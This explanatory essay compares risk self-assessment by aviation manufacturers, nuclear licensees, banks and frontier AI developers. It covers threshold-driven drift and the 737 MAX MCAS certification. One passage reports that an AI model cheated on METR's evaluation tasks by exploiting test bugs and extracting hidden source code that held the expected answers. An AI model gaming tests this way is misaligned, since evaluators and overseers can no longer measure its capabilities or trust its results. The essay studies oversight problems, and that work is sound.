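# Developer-produced AI risk estimates and the lessons of delegated aviation certification

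## Who estimates the risk and who relies on the estimate

In several industries, the company that builds or runs a hazardous machine also produces the main estimate of how hazardous it is. An aircraft manufacturer calculates how often a flight-control system will fail, and the owner of a nuclear plant calculates how often an accident will damage the reactor core. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at the limit of current capability, assess whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or could act outside human control.

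A company estimates the risk of its own product because it has the drawings, the test data and the engineers who understand them, and an outsider might need years to catch up. But the company also wants to sell or operate the product, and a high risk estimate can delay or prevent that. So regulators, customers and the public depend on an estimate from the party with the most to gain from a low one.

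Governments have often delegated regulatory work to the companies they regulate. According to *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, a 2019 Brookings analysis, the usual justification is that agencies lack staff and expertise, which industry can supply. The practice isn't limited to aviation. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, has delegated parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees. The analysis expects problems when the company gains by withholding information from the regulator, when the regulator lacks the expertise or staff to follow the technical detail, and when the company has political influence over the agency. It bases these conditions on the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, killing 346 people, after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing.

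### Estimates and thresholds

A risk estimate is a stated probability, frequency or graded level for a defined harm. "One core-damaging accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation" is a risk estimate. So is "very low" if the author names the harm.

An acceptance threshold is the value or grade that a risk estimate must meet before a product or activity may go ahead. The analyst usually knows the threshold before starting work. An engineer who calculates eight failures per billion hours, against a limit of one, can see that the design does not pass, and can then change the design or revisit the calculation.

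### Severity classes in aviation

US aviation rules sort failures of an aircraft's systems into classes by severity, and the worse the class, the rarer the manufacturer must show the failure to be. The definitions and limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers on complying with these rules. A further class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit.

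| Severity class | Effect of the failure | How often it may happen | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; the crew copes easily | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, or significantly more work for the crew | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
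| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly 3 million hours in all. Across that fleet, a major failure with a probability exactly at its limit would happen about 30 times a year, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once in 330 years.

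The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough division. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the starting objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would miss the overall objective by a factor of three.

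No manufacturer can establish such a number by testing, because the imaginary fleet above would need more than three centuries to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how those failures combine. The FAA's numerical limits are guidelines without the force of law, and for hazardous and catastrophic failures, a calculated value up to three times the limit can still count as meeting it. The regulation itself requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", and the agency considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that.

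One requirement does not depend on a probability estimate. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. There are narrow exceptions, such as failures so physically implausible that the FAA agrees they will never happen.

The choice of class, made before any calculation, therefore has a large effect on the limit. Choosing between major and hazardous depends partly on judging whether the failure would give pilots significantly more to do, or so much that nobody could count on them to do it correctly. If an analyst chooses major instead of hazardous, the limit becomes a hundred times looser, even though the aircraft is the same. Moving a failure from catastrophic to hazardous loosens the limit by the same factor and also lifts the ban on single failures.

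### Core damage frequency in nuclear power

The nuclear industry uses a more elaborate calculation called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines failure probabilities along accident sequences into an overall frequency of harm. Analysts begin with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a broken pipe. They draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system works or fails, and calculate the chance of each failure with fault trees, which break a system down into its parts. The *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that analysts multiply the frequency of the first event by the probabilities of the failures that follow, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences with the same outcome.

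One example is a loss of offsite power, in which a storm or grid fault cuts the plant off from outside electricity. Even after the reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat that the plant must remove. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) cites risk analyses in which this event accounts for most of the risk from internal events at some plants. In the three steps below, the first number is real but old, and the other two are invented for illustration.

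1. The plant loses outside power. *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011) gives a frequency of about 0.028 per year of reactor operation, from 37 events.
2. Both emergency diesel generators fail. If each fails 3 times in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail about 1 time in 1,000: a probability of 0.001.
3. The crew does not restore power before the core overheats. Say this happens 1 time in 10: a probability of 0.1.

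The sequence then has a frequency of 0.028 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000028 per year, or about once in 360,000 years of operation. A real PRA contains thousands or even millions of such sequences. Adding up the frequencies of all those that damage the core gives the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

The second step relies heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. Contaminated fuel or a flood could disable both at once, and the true probability would then be much closer to 3 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000. PRA analysts model such common causes separately, but they can only model the ones they think of.

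*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC guide (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), collects recent estimates for 61 US reactors. They range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. Each estimate is highly uncertain. In most of the older studies that calculated the uncertainty, the upper and lower ends of the range differed by a factor of nearly ten or more, and the range generally covered only uncertainty about the model's inputs, not about whether the model itself was right.

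Most of the 61 estimates reached the NRC because a licensee, a company licensed to operate a nuclear plant, was requesting something, typically a change to a requirement such as how long it may leave a piece of equipment out of service. For such requests, the threshold applies to the change in core damage frequency, and NRC guidance sets the threshold for a "small" increase at one in a million per reactor-year.

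Suppose the owner of the example plant wants more time for generator repairs, and the extra time would raise the chance of losing both generators from 0.001 to 0.0015. The core damage frequency would rise by 1.4 in a million, just over the threshold. If the analysts had judged that the crew fails to restore power 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 10, the increase would have been 0.7 in a million, which counts as small. Crews rarely face this situation, so there is little experience to check either judgement against. The NRC deliberately does not treat the threshold as a strict cutoff, for reasons like this. As Siu and colleagues stress, it weighs the number together with safety margins, backup layers of protection and compliance with existing rules.

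### Safety cases and AI risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include a PRA or other calculations, but it consists mainly of a chain of claims that a reader can inspect one by one. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, report that six British industries use the method and describe how a frontier developer might apply it. The developer first defines the system and the setting it will run in, then breaks "this will not cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the theft of the model or its use in making a weapon. It then argues that the parts of the system, individually and in combination, are unlikely to produce any of these outcomes.

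The simplest argument is that the model is incapable of causing the harm. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists ways someone could use the model to cause it. The team then designs tasks that anyone using those methods would have to complete, and the developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training aimed at them. The argument can fail if a real attacker thinks of a method that the red team missed.

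In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case and a separate evaluator, perhaps a regulator, judges it. They define the goal as keeping the probability of catastrophe below an acceptable threshold over the period of use, and give 0.1% purely as an example. The developer may choose whether to attach probabilities to the separate claims.

Frontier developers publish two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy on catastrophic risk. It lists dangerous capabilities and sets, for each, a level at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A risk report is the developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Few of the claims in these documents are probabilities; most either give a rating in words, such as "very low", or state whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

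Neither a capability finding nor a graded term such as "very low" fully substitutes for a limit per flight hour. A capability finding describes what a model can do in a test. How often harm would follow also depends on how many people try to cause it, how far they would get without the model, and whether the safeguards hold, and a developer can measure little of that before release. Aviation also uses graded terms, but "extremely remote" has a written definition and a numerical range there, so two engineers can tell when they disagree about it. A "very low" risk of catastrophe from AI has no agreed range, so a reader cannot tell whether the writer meant one in a thousand or one in a million.

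Developers can fairly reply that they lack the decades of failure records that aircraft and reactor engineers have, and that a number produced without such data would look more exact than it is. The nuclear ranges are wide, which suggests that even good records reduce the uncertainty only partly.

### Three arrangements compared

Aviation, nuclear power and AI differ most in what happens after someone writes the risk estimate. In delegated certification, a regulator authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make approval findings on the regulator's behalf; the FAA calls these employees unit members. A nuclear licensee runs its own probabilistic risk assessment but must submit the result to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it wants a change approved. In most places, a frontier AI developer can release a model without any authority's approval.

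| Arrangement | Who writes the estimate | Who may reject it | What threshold applies | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer making findings for the FAA | The manufacturer's engineers | Unit members, who are also its employees, and the FAA | The limit for the severity class, plus the ban on catastrophic single failures | Investigators examine the crash; regulators can ground the fleet |
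| Licensee with a PRA that the NRC reviews | The licensee's analysts | The NRC | Core damage frequency and changes in it, weighed with other requirements | The NRC can inspect more closely or demand changes, if the error comes to light |
| Frontier developer assessing itself | The developer's staff | In most places, only the developer | Capability levels or grades that the developer sets and can revise | The developer decides whether to restrict the model; authorities mostly act after harm |

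The power to reject an estimate is of little use without the means to check it. The NRC is the best equipped of the three to check estimates, because it maintains its own risk models for every commercial reactor operating in the United States and can compare a licensee's estimate with its own. Most of these models cover only accidents that start inside a plant running at power, and few cover fires, earthquakes or floods.

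The factor in the last column affects how much reason the writer of an estimate has to be careful. Brookings notes that some analysts expected aircraft manufacturers to police themselves, because a crash tends to come soon after the mistake and investigators can usually trace it to the company responsible. The 737 MAX is strong evidence against relying on this pressure, but the pressure does exist, and it is weaker for nuclear power and AI. A nuclear plant's estimated core damage frequency could be ten times too low, and the plant might still run for its whole life without an accident. A person who misuses an AI model may leave little trace of how much it helped.

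Outside review of frontier developers depends heavily on their cooperation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most of it draws on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

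## How risk estimates drift toward acceptable values

Drift is a systematic movement of reported estimates toward the permitted side of an acceptance threshold. The permitted side is the low one for an accident frequency, and for a capability test it is the side on which the AI model is too weak to cause the harm. Drift is systematic when the errors are in the same direction across many estimates, since a single low figure may be chance. The baseline is what the same analysts would have reported if nothing had depended on the answer. Nobody can observe that baseline for a single estimate, so drift is hard to prove.

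A risk estimate can drift too low even when the report contains no false statements and the analyst sincerely believes every assumption in it.

### What separates drift from other errors

Fraud requires someone to report a number that they know is misleading. Drift can be hard to tell from fraud, as it was at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. One of the bank's units was losing money on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Dealers quote a range of prices for such contracts, and the unit had valued its holdings near the middle of the range. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the traders began to pick more favourable prices as the losses grew, mostly still within the range. In May the bank's controller accepted their reported first-quarter loss of $719 million, although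 midpoint prices would have given about $1.2 billion, and called the practice consistent with the industry's. In July the bank added $660 million to the loss. By then its investigators had listened to recorded phone calls in which staff disparaged their own valuations, and the bank concluded that the staff had not acted in good faith. The prices under review were the same in May and July, so the controller could not have told drift from fraud by looking at them.

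Honest revision means changing an estimate because of new evidence, whichever way the evidence points. The same unit also provides a hard case here. In January 2012 it exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could plausibly lose over a short period, for four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On January 30 it switched to a new model, which immediately halved the figure and ended the breach. Analysts had concluded that the old model overstated the risk, and they may have been sincere. In May the bank withdrew the new model after finding formula errors and a reliance on error-prone manual data entry. The timing of the switch is suspicious because it seems unlikely that the unit would have rushed out a model that doubled the figure.

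General optimism lowers an analyst's estimates even when no decision depends on them, but drift toward acceptable values should fade in that case. A bank that is short of capital and reports unusually low risk on its loans has a motive to understate that risk, because riskier loans require more capital. Its low estimates could also reflect optimism, since bold managers might both run the bank with little capital and sincerely think well of its borrowers.

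An estimate can also be too low because nobody thought of a failure mode. In the nuclear example above, contaminated fuel could disable both emergency generators at once. If this never occurred to the analysts, the estimate is incomplete, but the omission can be explained without any pressure from the threshold. If someone raised the possibility and the team left it out because nobody had data on it, the final report would look the same. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the team treated reassuring factors that also lacked data, such as a spare pump that might have saved the reactor. If the team counted the pump but left out the contaminated fuel, the omission is part of a drift toward an acceptable value.

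### How an estimate moves

Suppose an aircraft's ice detector can fail, and the crew may then fly on while ice builds up on the wings. Engineers class the result as hazardous, so the limit is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They estimate the risk by multiplying five factors. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Best judgement | Shaded by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fails, per flight hour | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
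| The failure triggers no warning | 50% | 25% |
| The aircraft is in icing conditions | 20% | 10% |
| The backup alarm does not sound | 30% | 15% |
| The crew does not notice the ice in time | 10% | 5% |
| **All five together** | **3 in 1 million** | **about 9 in 100 million** |

Halving each of the five factors divides the result by 32. The best-judgement estimate exceeds the limit by a factor of 30, so the shaded version just passes. Few reviewers would dispute whether crews miss the ice 10% or 5% of the time, and the same goes for the other rows. Four halvings might be enough, since they give about 19 in 100 million, which is within the FAA's threefold allowance.

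If ordinary error were equally likely to double or halve each of the five factors, independently of the others, all five would be too low only 1 time in 32. If the engineers all prefer low values, this outcome is far more likely, even if each engineer works on one row and never sees the others.

The engineers could also pass without changing any of these numbers, by classing the failure as major instead of hazardous. The original 3 in 1 million is well within the looser limit. Because the class is chosen first, everyone afterwards can work carefully and honestly toward a standard that is too easy. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS, a 737 MAX flight-control function covered in the next section, affected this stage of its analysis.

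An analyst can also keep revising a risk estimate until it passes. A failed calculation is a good reason to look for mistakes, and the mistakes found may be real. But the search ends once the estimate passes, so any mistakes that make the risk look too low stay in. Suppose there are five defensible ways to do a calculation, each with a 20% chance of passing. An analyst who tries them in turn and stops at the first pass will succeed 67% of the time, if the chances are independent. Versions of one analysis usually share data and assumptions, so the real increase would be smaller. A reader who sees only the last version can't tell how many came before it.

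Something similar happens when people recheck only the unwelcome results. Suppose a company asks 20 engineers whether a product has a dangerous flaw, and plans to delay the launch if at least half say yes. Ten think it does and ten think it doesn't, but two in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The errors cancel, so the first count is still correct at 10 yes and 10 no.

The company now talks to the ten who said yes, to make sure they understood. Two of them had not, and they change their answers to no. Both corrections are honest and accurate, and the number of wrong answers falls from four to two. But the count is now 8 yes to 12 no, and the launch goes ahead. The company never talks to the two engineers who mistakenly said no. If it had talked to everyone, the yes count would have stayed at 10, and if it had talked to a random half, the count would have stayed at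 10 on average.

Following up only the alarming answers can make the total more accurate. Suppose 10 people in 100 see a flaw, and one in ten of those who see it and one in ten of those who don't misread the question and give the wrong answer. At first 18 people say yes, and 9 of them are mistaken. Checking those 18 lowers the count to 9, much closer to the true 10. But any error that remains makes the count too low, because nobody checks the answers that were wrongly reassuring. Anthropic's staff survey about its model Claude Opus 4.6, which a later section examines, raises the same issue.

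People may also dismiss an unwelcome result after little checking. In February 2012, one of JPMorgan's risk measures indicated that the derivatives portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Staff in the unit called the projection "garbage", according to the Senate Subcommittee. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

Finally, the people in charge can keep the estimate and change the threshold. The JPMorgan unit exceeded its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The original limit may have been too strict, but people tend to reach that conclusion when they are about to exceed it. Frontier developers mostly set their own capability thresholds, so they can also loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

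### How far one scoring choice can move a number

The ice detector case needed five separate choices, but a June 2026 test of an AI model shows that a single choice can change a result by a factor of more than 20.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate how long each task takes an expert and then fit a curve to the model's results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

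GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

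None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do, and dropping such attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under the standard rule and above it under either alternative. A developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the safeguards were required. This did not happen here. METR already had its standard rule, published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term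 trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### How to detect drift

When many estimates are held to the same limit, an investigator can check whether they cluster just under it. True values usually spread out fairly smoothly, so a cluster just below the limit and a gap just above it suggest that something has shifted the reported values. This happened with auditors' pollution readings in the Indian state of Gujarat, the site of an experiment described later. But the cluster can also reflect true values, because engineers often improve a design until it passes and then stop, since further improvement costs money. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator has to measure some of the same objects again.

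Another approach is to have several assessors rate the same object. If they all have the same information, differences between their ratings can't come from the object itself, and one can check whether assessors with more to gain give lower ratings. This doesn't reveal a bias they all share, but back-testing (comparing earlier estimates with what later happened) can, though only if the event happens often enough to count.

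Banking allows both of these methods. Many banks lend to the same companies, and enough companies fail each year to check the estimates.

### Evidence from banks

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under Basel II, an international agreement, large banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for each loan. The main input is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital requirement, and banks generally want to hold less capital. Unlike an aircraft system, an individual loan has no single pass mark, but the bank as a whole must meet a minimum ratio of capital to risk-adjusted assets, and lower estimates help it do so.

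Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used US data on large loans that several banks had made together. Between 2010 and 2013, fifteen banks reported their estimates of the probability of default for about 7,600 borrowers. For each loan and quarter, the researchers compared each bank's estimate with the median among the banks sharing the loan. The probability of default depends only on the borrower, so the estimates should have been similar. But on average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

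Banks with less capital estimated lower default probabilities. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower tended to give an estimate 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. The relationship was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where lowering the estimate would save more capital, and for borrowers not listed on a stock exchange, where banks have more discretion because less information is public.

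Plosser and Santos also tested whether banks with little capital were just more willing to take risks. They compared each bank with itself over time to remove lasting differences in attitudes to risk, and the relationship remained. It also held when they accounted for the possibility that some banks pick only the loans they think well of. The default estimates of low-capital banks explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set rates using information they left out of their estimates. However, in one version of the test, the effect among US banks alone was similar in size but not statistically significant. The study also compares banks only with one another, so it can't show which of them was right.

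Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could check that in *The limits of model-based regulation* because they had data on which German borrowers later defaulted. Their design relies on the gradual introduction of Basel II. Forty-five German banks adopted the new approach, but supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans before a bank could use them to set capital. So for several years, a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not others. A company could have one loan of each kind, from different banks.

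For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital. The estimates that affected capital were also lower on average than the actual default rate in every year from 2008 to 2012. Those that didn't were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. This is strong evidence against general optimism as the explanation, since optimism should have lowered both sets of estimates.

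The researchers sorted the loans with capital at stake into four equal groups by reported risk. The last two columns show the capital needed per €100 of lending not covered by collateral.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital based on estimates | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times higher | €1.90 | €6.10 |
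| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times higher | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times higher | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times higher | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the group that looked safest, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. If capital requirements had reflected actual defaults, the researchers roughly calculate that the banks would have had to hold another €34.7 billion against this lending, an increase of 76%.

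Behn and colleagues argue that the underestimation was worst for the safest loans because the capital formula is steepest there, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low capital had a stronger effect for the riskier loans. They explained this with the same formula, because on its flatter part a bank must cut the estimate further to save the same amount. They measured the differences in percentage points, while the table above uses ratios, which may account for some of the disagreement. Since the formula can explain either pattern, it is weaker evidence of a motive than the comparison between loans with and without capital at stake.

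The reason the estimates became too low is less clear. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly, and supervisors could easily have spotted a sudden drop. The problem was worse in loans that banks made after the reform. Banks could not easily change the models without permission, but some inputs were matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management, and a bank could leave out bad news about them. The estimates could also have become too low without any manipulation. Banks may offer the best terms to companies that their models happen to overrate, win those loans, and so end up with many overrated borrowers.

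Behn and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk estimates affected capital requirements, even to the same company in the same year. This suggests the banks knew about the risk. The researchers nevertheless say their paper is not about outright fraud, and the data don't show what any particular employee believed.

Supervisors had approved all of these models. They assessed each model separately, with data on fewer loans than the researchers had, and did not see the interest rates. The researchers had about 238,000 loan records with capital at stake, and between 2 and 3% of those loans defaulted each year. A similar test is not possible for catastrophic failures in aviation or core-damaging nuclear accidents. Even if the core damage frequency at 61 reactors were ten times the median estimate, the average wait for an accident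 at any of them would be about 33 years. Analysts in these industries can back-test some of the inputs, such as how often a generator fails to start, but they depend on the model for the total risk.

### Conservative margins

Engineers often choose pessimistic values on purpose, which might make their estimates too high. The bank data also contain overestimates. When Behn and colleagues grouped the loans by how much capital the bank had, the pattern reversed in the best-capitalised group, where the estimates were above the actual default rates. JPMorgan's analysts might also have been right that their old model overstated the risk.

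The objection could apply to the ice detector. If the engineers had doubled each of the five factors to be safe, the true risk would be about 9 in 100 million, and the "shaded" column would be the accurate one. The table doesn't show which column is closer to the truth, so calling the change drift requires evidence from outside the calculation, such as records of how often crews notice ice.

But margins don't prevent drift. An estimate that starts ten times too high and is revised down by a factor of five still errs on the safe side, but it has lost most of the allowance that might have covered a failure mode nobody thought of. Analysts also have more reason to look for excessive caution in a calculation that fails than in one that passes. Even if they remove only excessive margins, the resulting set of estimates can still be biased, for the same reason that the engineers' survey went wrong.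 A reviewer can check for this by asking for every revision, including those made before the final report, and counting how many made approval less likely.

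## Delegated certification and the 737 MAX safety analysis

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classed this failure as major, two classes below catastrophic. The failure happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off. The FAA had given Boeing employees the authority to approve the safety documents for MCAS on its behalf.

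### How the FAA delegates its work

US law (49 U.S.C. 44702(d)) allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate to a qualified private person. The agency has used such designees for decades. In 2005 it restructured the system and created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives manufacturers wider authority to do certification work themselves. Boeing paid the unit members who made findings under its ODA, and it also selected them when it developed the MAX.

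After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. None of the FAA members had worked on that certification. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA kept responsibility for deciding which rules the aircraft had to meet, making the compliance findings it chose to retain, auditing Boeing's ODA and issuing the certificate.

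Most aviation authorities delegate work to industry to draw on its staff and expertise. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Those engineers audited the ODA and made the findings the FAA had retained, for five airliner programmes. JATR doubted that there were enough engineers, some of whom were new to certification.

At the start of the project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and it delegated more as the work went on. The safety documents related to MCAS were among the items that the FAA first retained and later delegated.

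A unit member with a difficult question had to try to resolve it within Boeing's ODA first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical matters, to better understand a documented FAA method, and the member then had to summarize the conversation for the ODA. JATR thought these rules might keep concerns from reaching the FAA.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the upward push. MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

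MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor's angle-of-attack reading was high. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel. They use these switches to set the stabiliser electrically so that the aircraft holds its path without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop these repeated movements, the crew had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric motor. They could then move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel.

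Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

### How Boeing reached "major"

The severity class came from a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function can fail and grade the consequences. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It reported that Boeing had considered the case that later occurred, in which MCAS activates without cause and moves the stabiliser as far as it can. Boeing classed this as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres used in routine flying.

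Boeing based the class on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the control column, for instance by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing did not invent them to get MCAS approved, so the result is harder to attribute to drift. Still, someone had to decide that assumptions written for flight controls in general were suitable for MCAS.

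Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the column to warn of a stall, and led to alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to identify, the accident crews had several at once and had to work out which procedure came first.

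#### Four seconds

Boeing also assumed a pilot reaction time, which JATR traces to FAA guidance for flight tests. Under that guidance, a test pilot often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before starting to recover. The delay is meant to make the test less favourable to the aircraft, but manufacturers seem to have turned it into a design assumption that an ordinary pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

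MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees. Boeing judged that a pilot could easily overcome this. But the first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian flight. At the same rate, those movements would be about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees, more than twice the 1.1 degrees that Boeing had assessed.

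JATR found no studies supporting the four-second assumption. Three of those seconds come from 1960s guidance, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer times even when the pilots expected the event, and in several FAA studies private pilots took many seconds, sometimes minutes. The guidance also required a manufacturer to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to show that one second was long enough.

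Boeing had its own evidence that a slower reaction could be disastrous. In one simulator scenario, a Boeing test pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and the result was "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats this finding as a missed warning. The run shows that the outcome depended heavily on reaction time and that even a professional test pilot could take longer than assumed, though a single run doesn't establish how often airline pilots would be slow.

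A separate test was based on slower stabiliser movement than an MCAS failure could produce. FAA rules require a manufacturer to show that the aircraft remains controllable after three seconds of unwanted trim. The MAX passed with the stabiliser displaced by 0.6 degrees, which is three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, the speed of the pilots' trim switches with the flaps up. At MCAS's speed, the displacement would have been 0.8 degrees. The difference is small, and the aircraft might have passed anyway.

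#### Credit for rare flight conditions

In another part of the analysis, Boeing classed an MCAS failure as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. It met this limit partly by counting the chance that the aircraft would be in a less usual part of its flight envelope, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The two probabilities multiply:

1 in 10,000 (the system fails) × 1 in 1,000 (the aircraft is in that part of the envelope) = 1 in 10 million.

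With this credit, the system could fail a thousand times more often than the stated limit and still pass. The 1 in 1,000 figure comes from an FAA guide to flight testing, where, in JATR's view, it is meant to help choose which conditions to fly, not to serve as a factor in a safety calculation. In any case, the accident aircraft were in ordinary flight after take-off, where the class was major and the limit even looser.

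### The change to MCAS during development

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. Air flows over the tail with less force at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, described the result as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

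Boeing's engineers wrote their safety assessment for Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not require updating the assessment.

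Boeing did consider whether the revised function was more dangerous. It told the NTSB that pilots had evaluated the function in a motion simulator and that its severity class had stayed the same. But the four assumptions about pilots remained in place.

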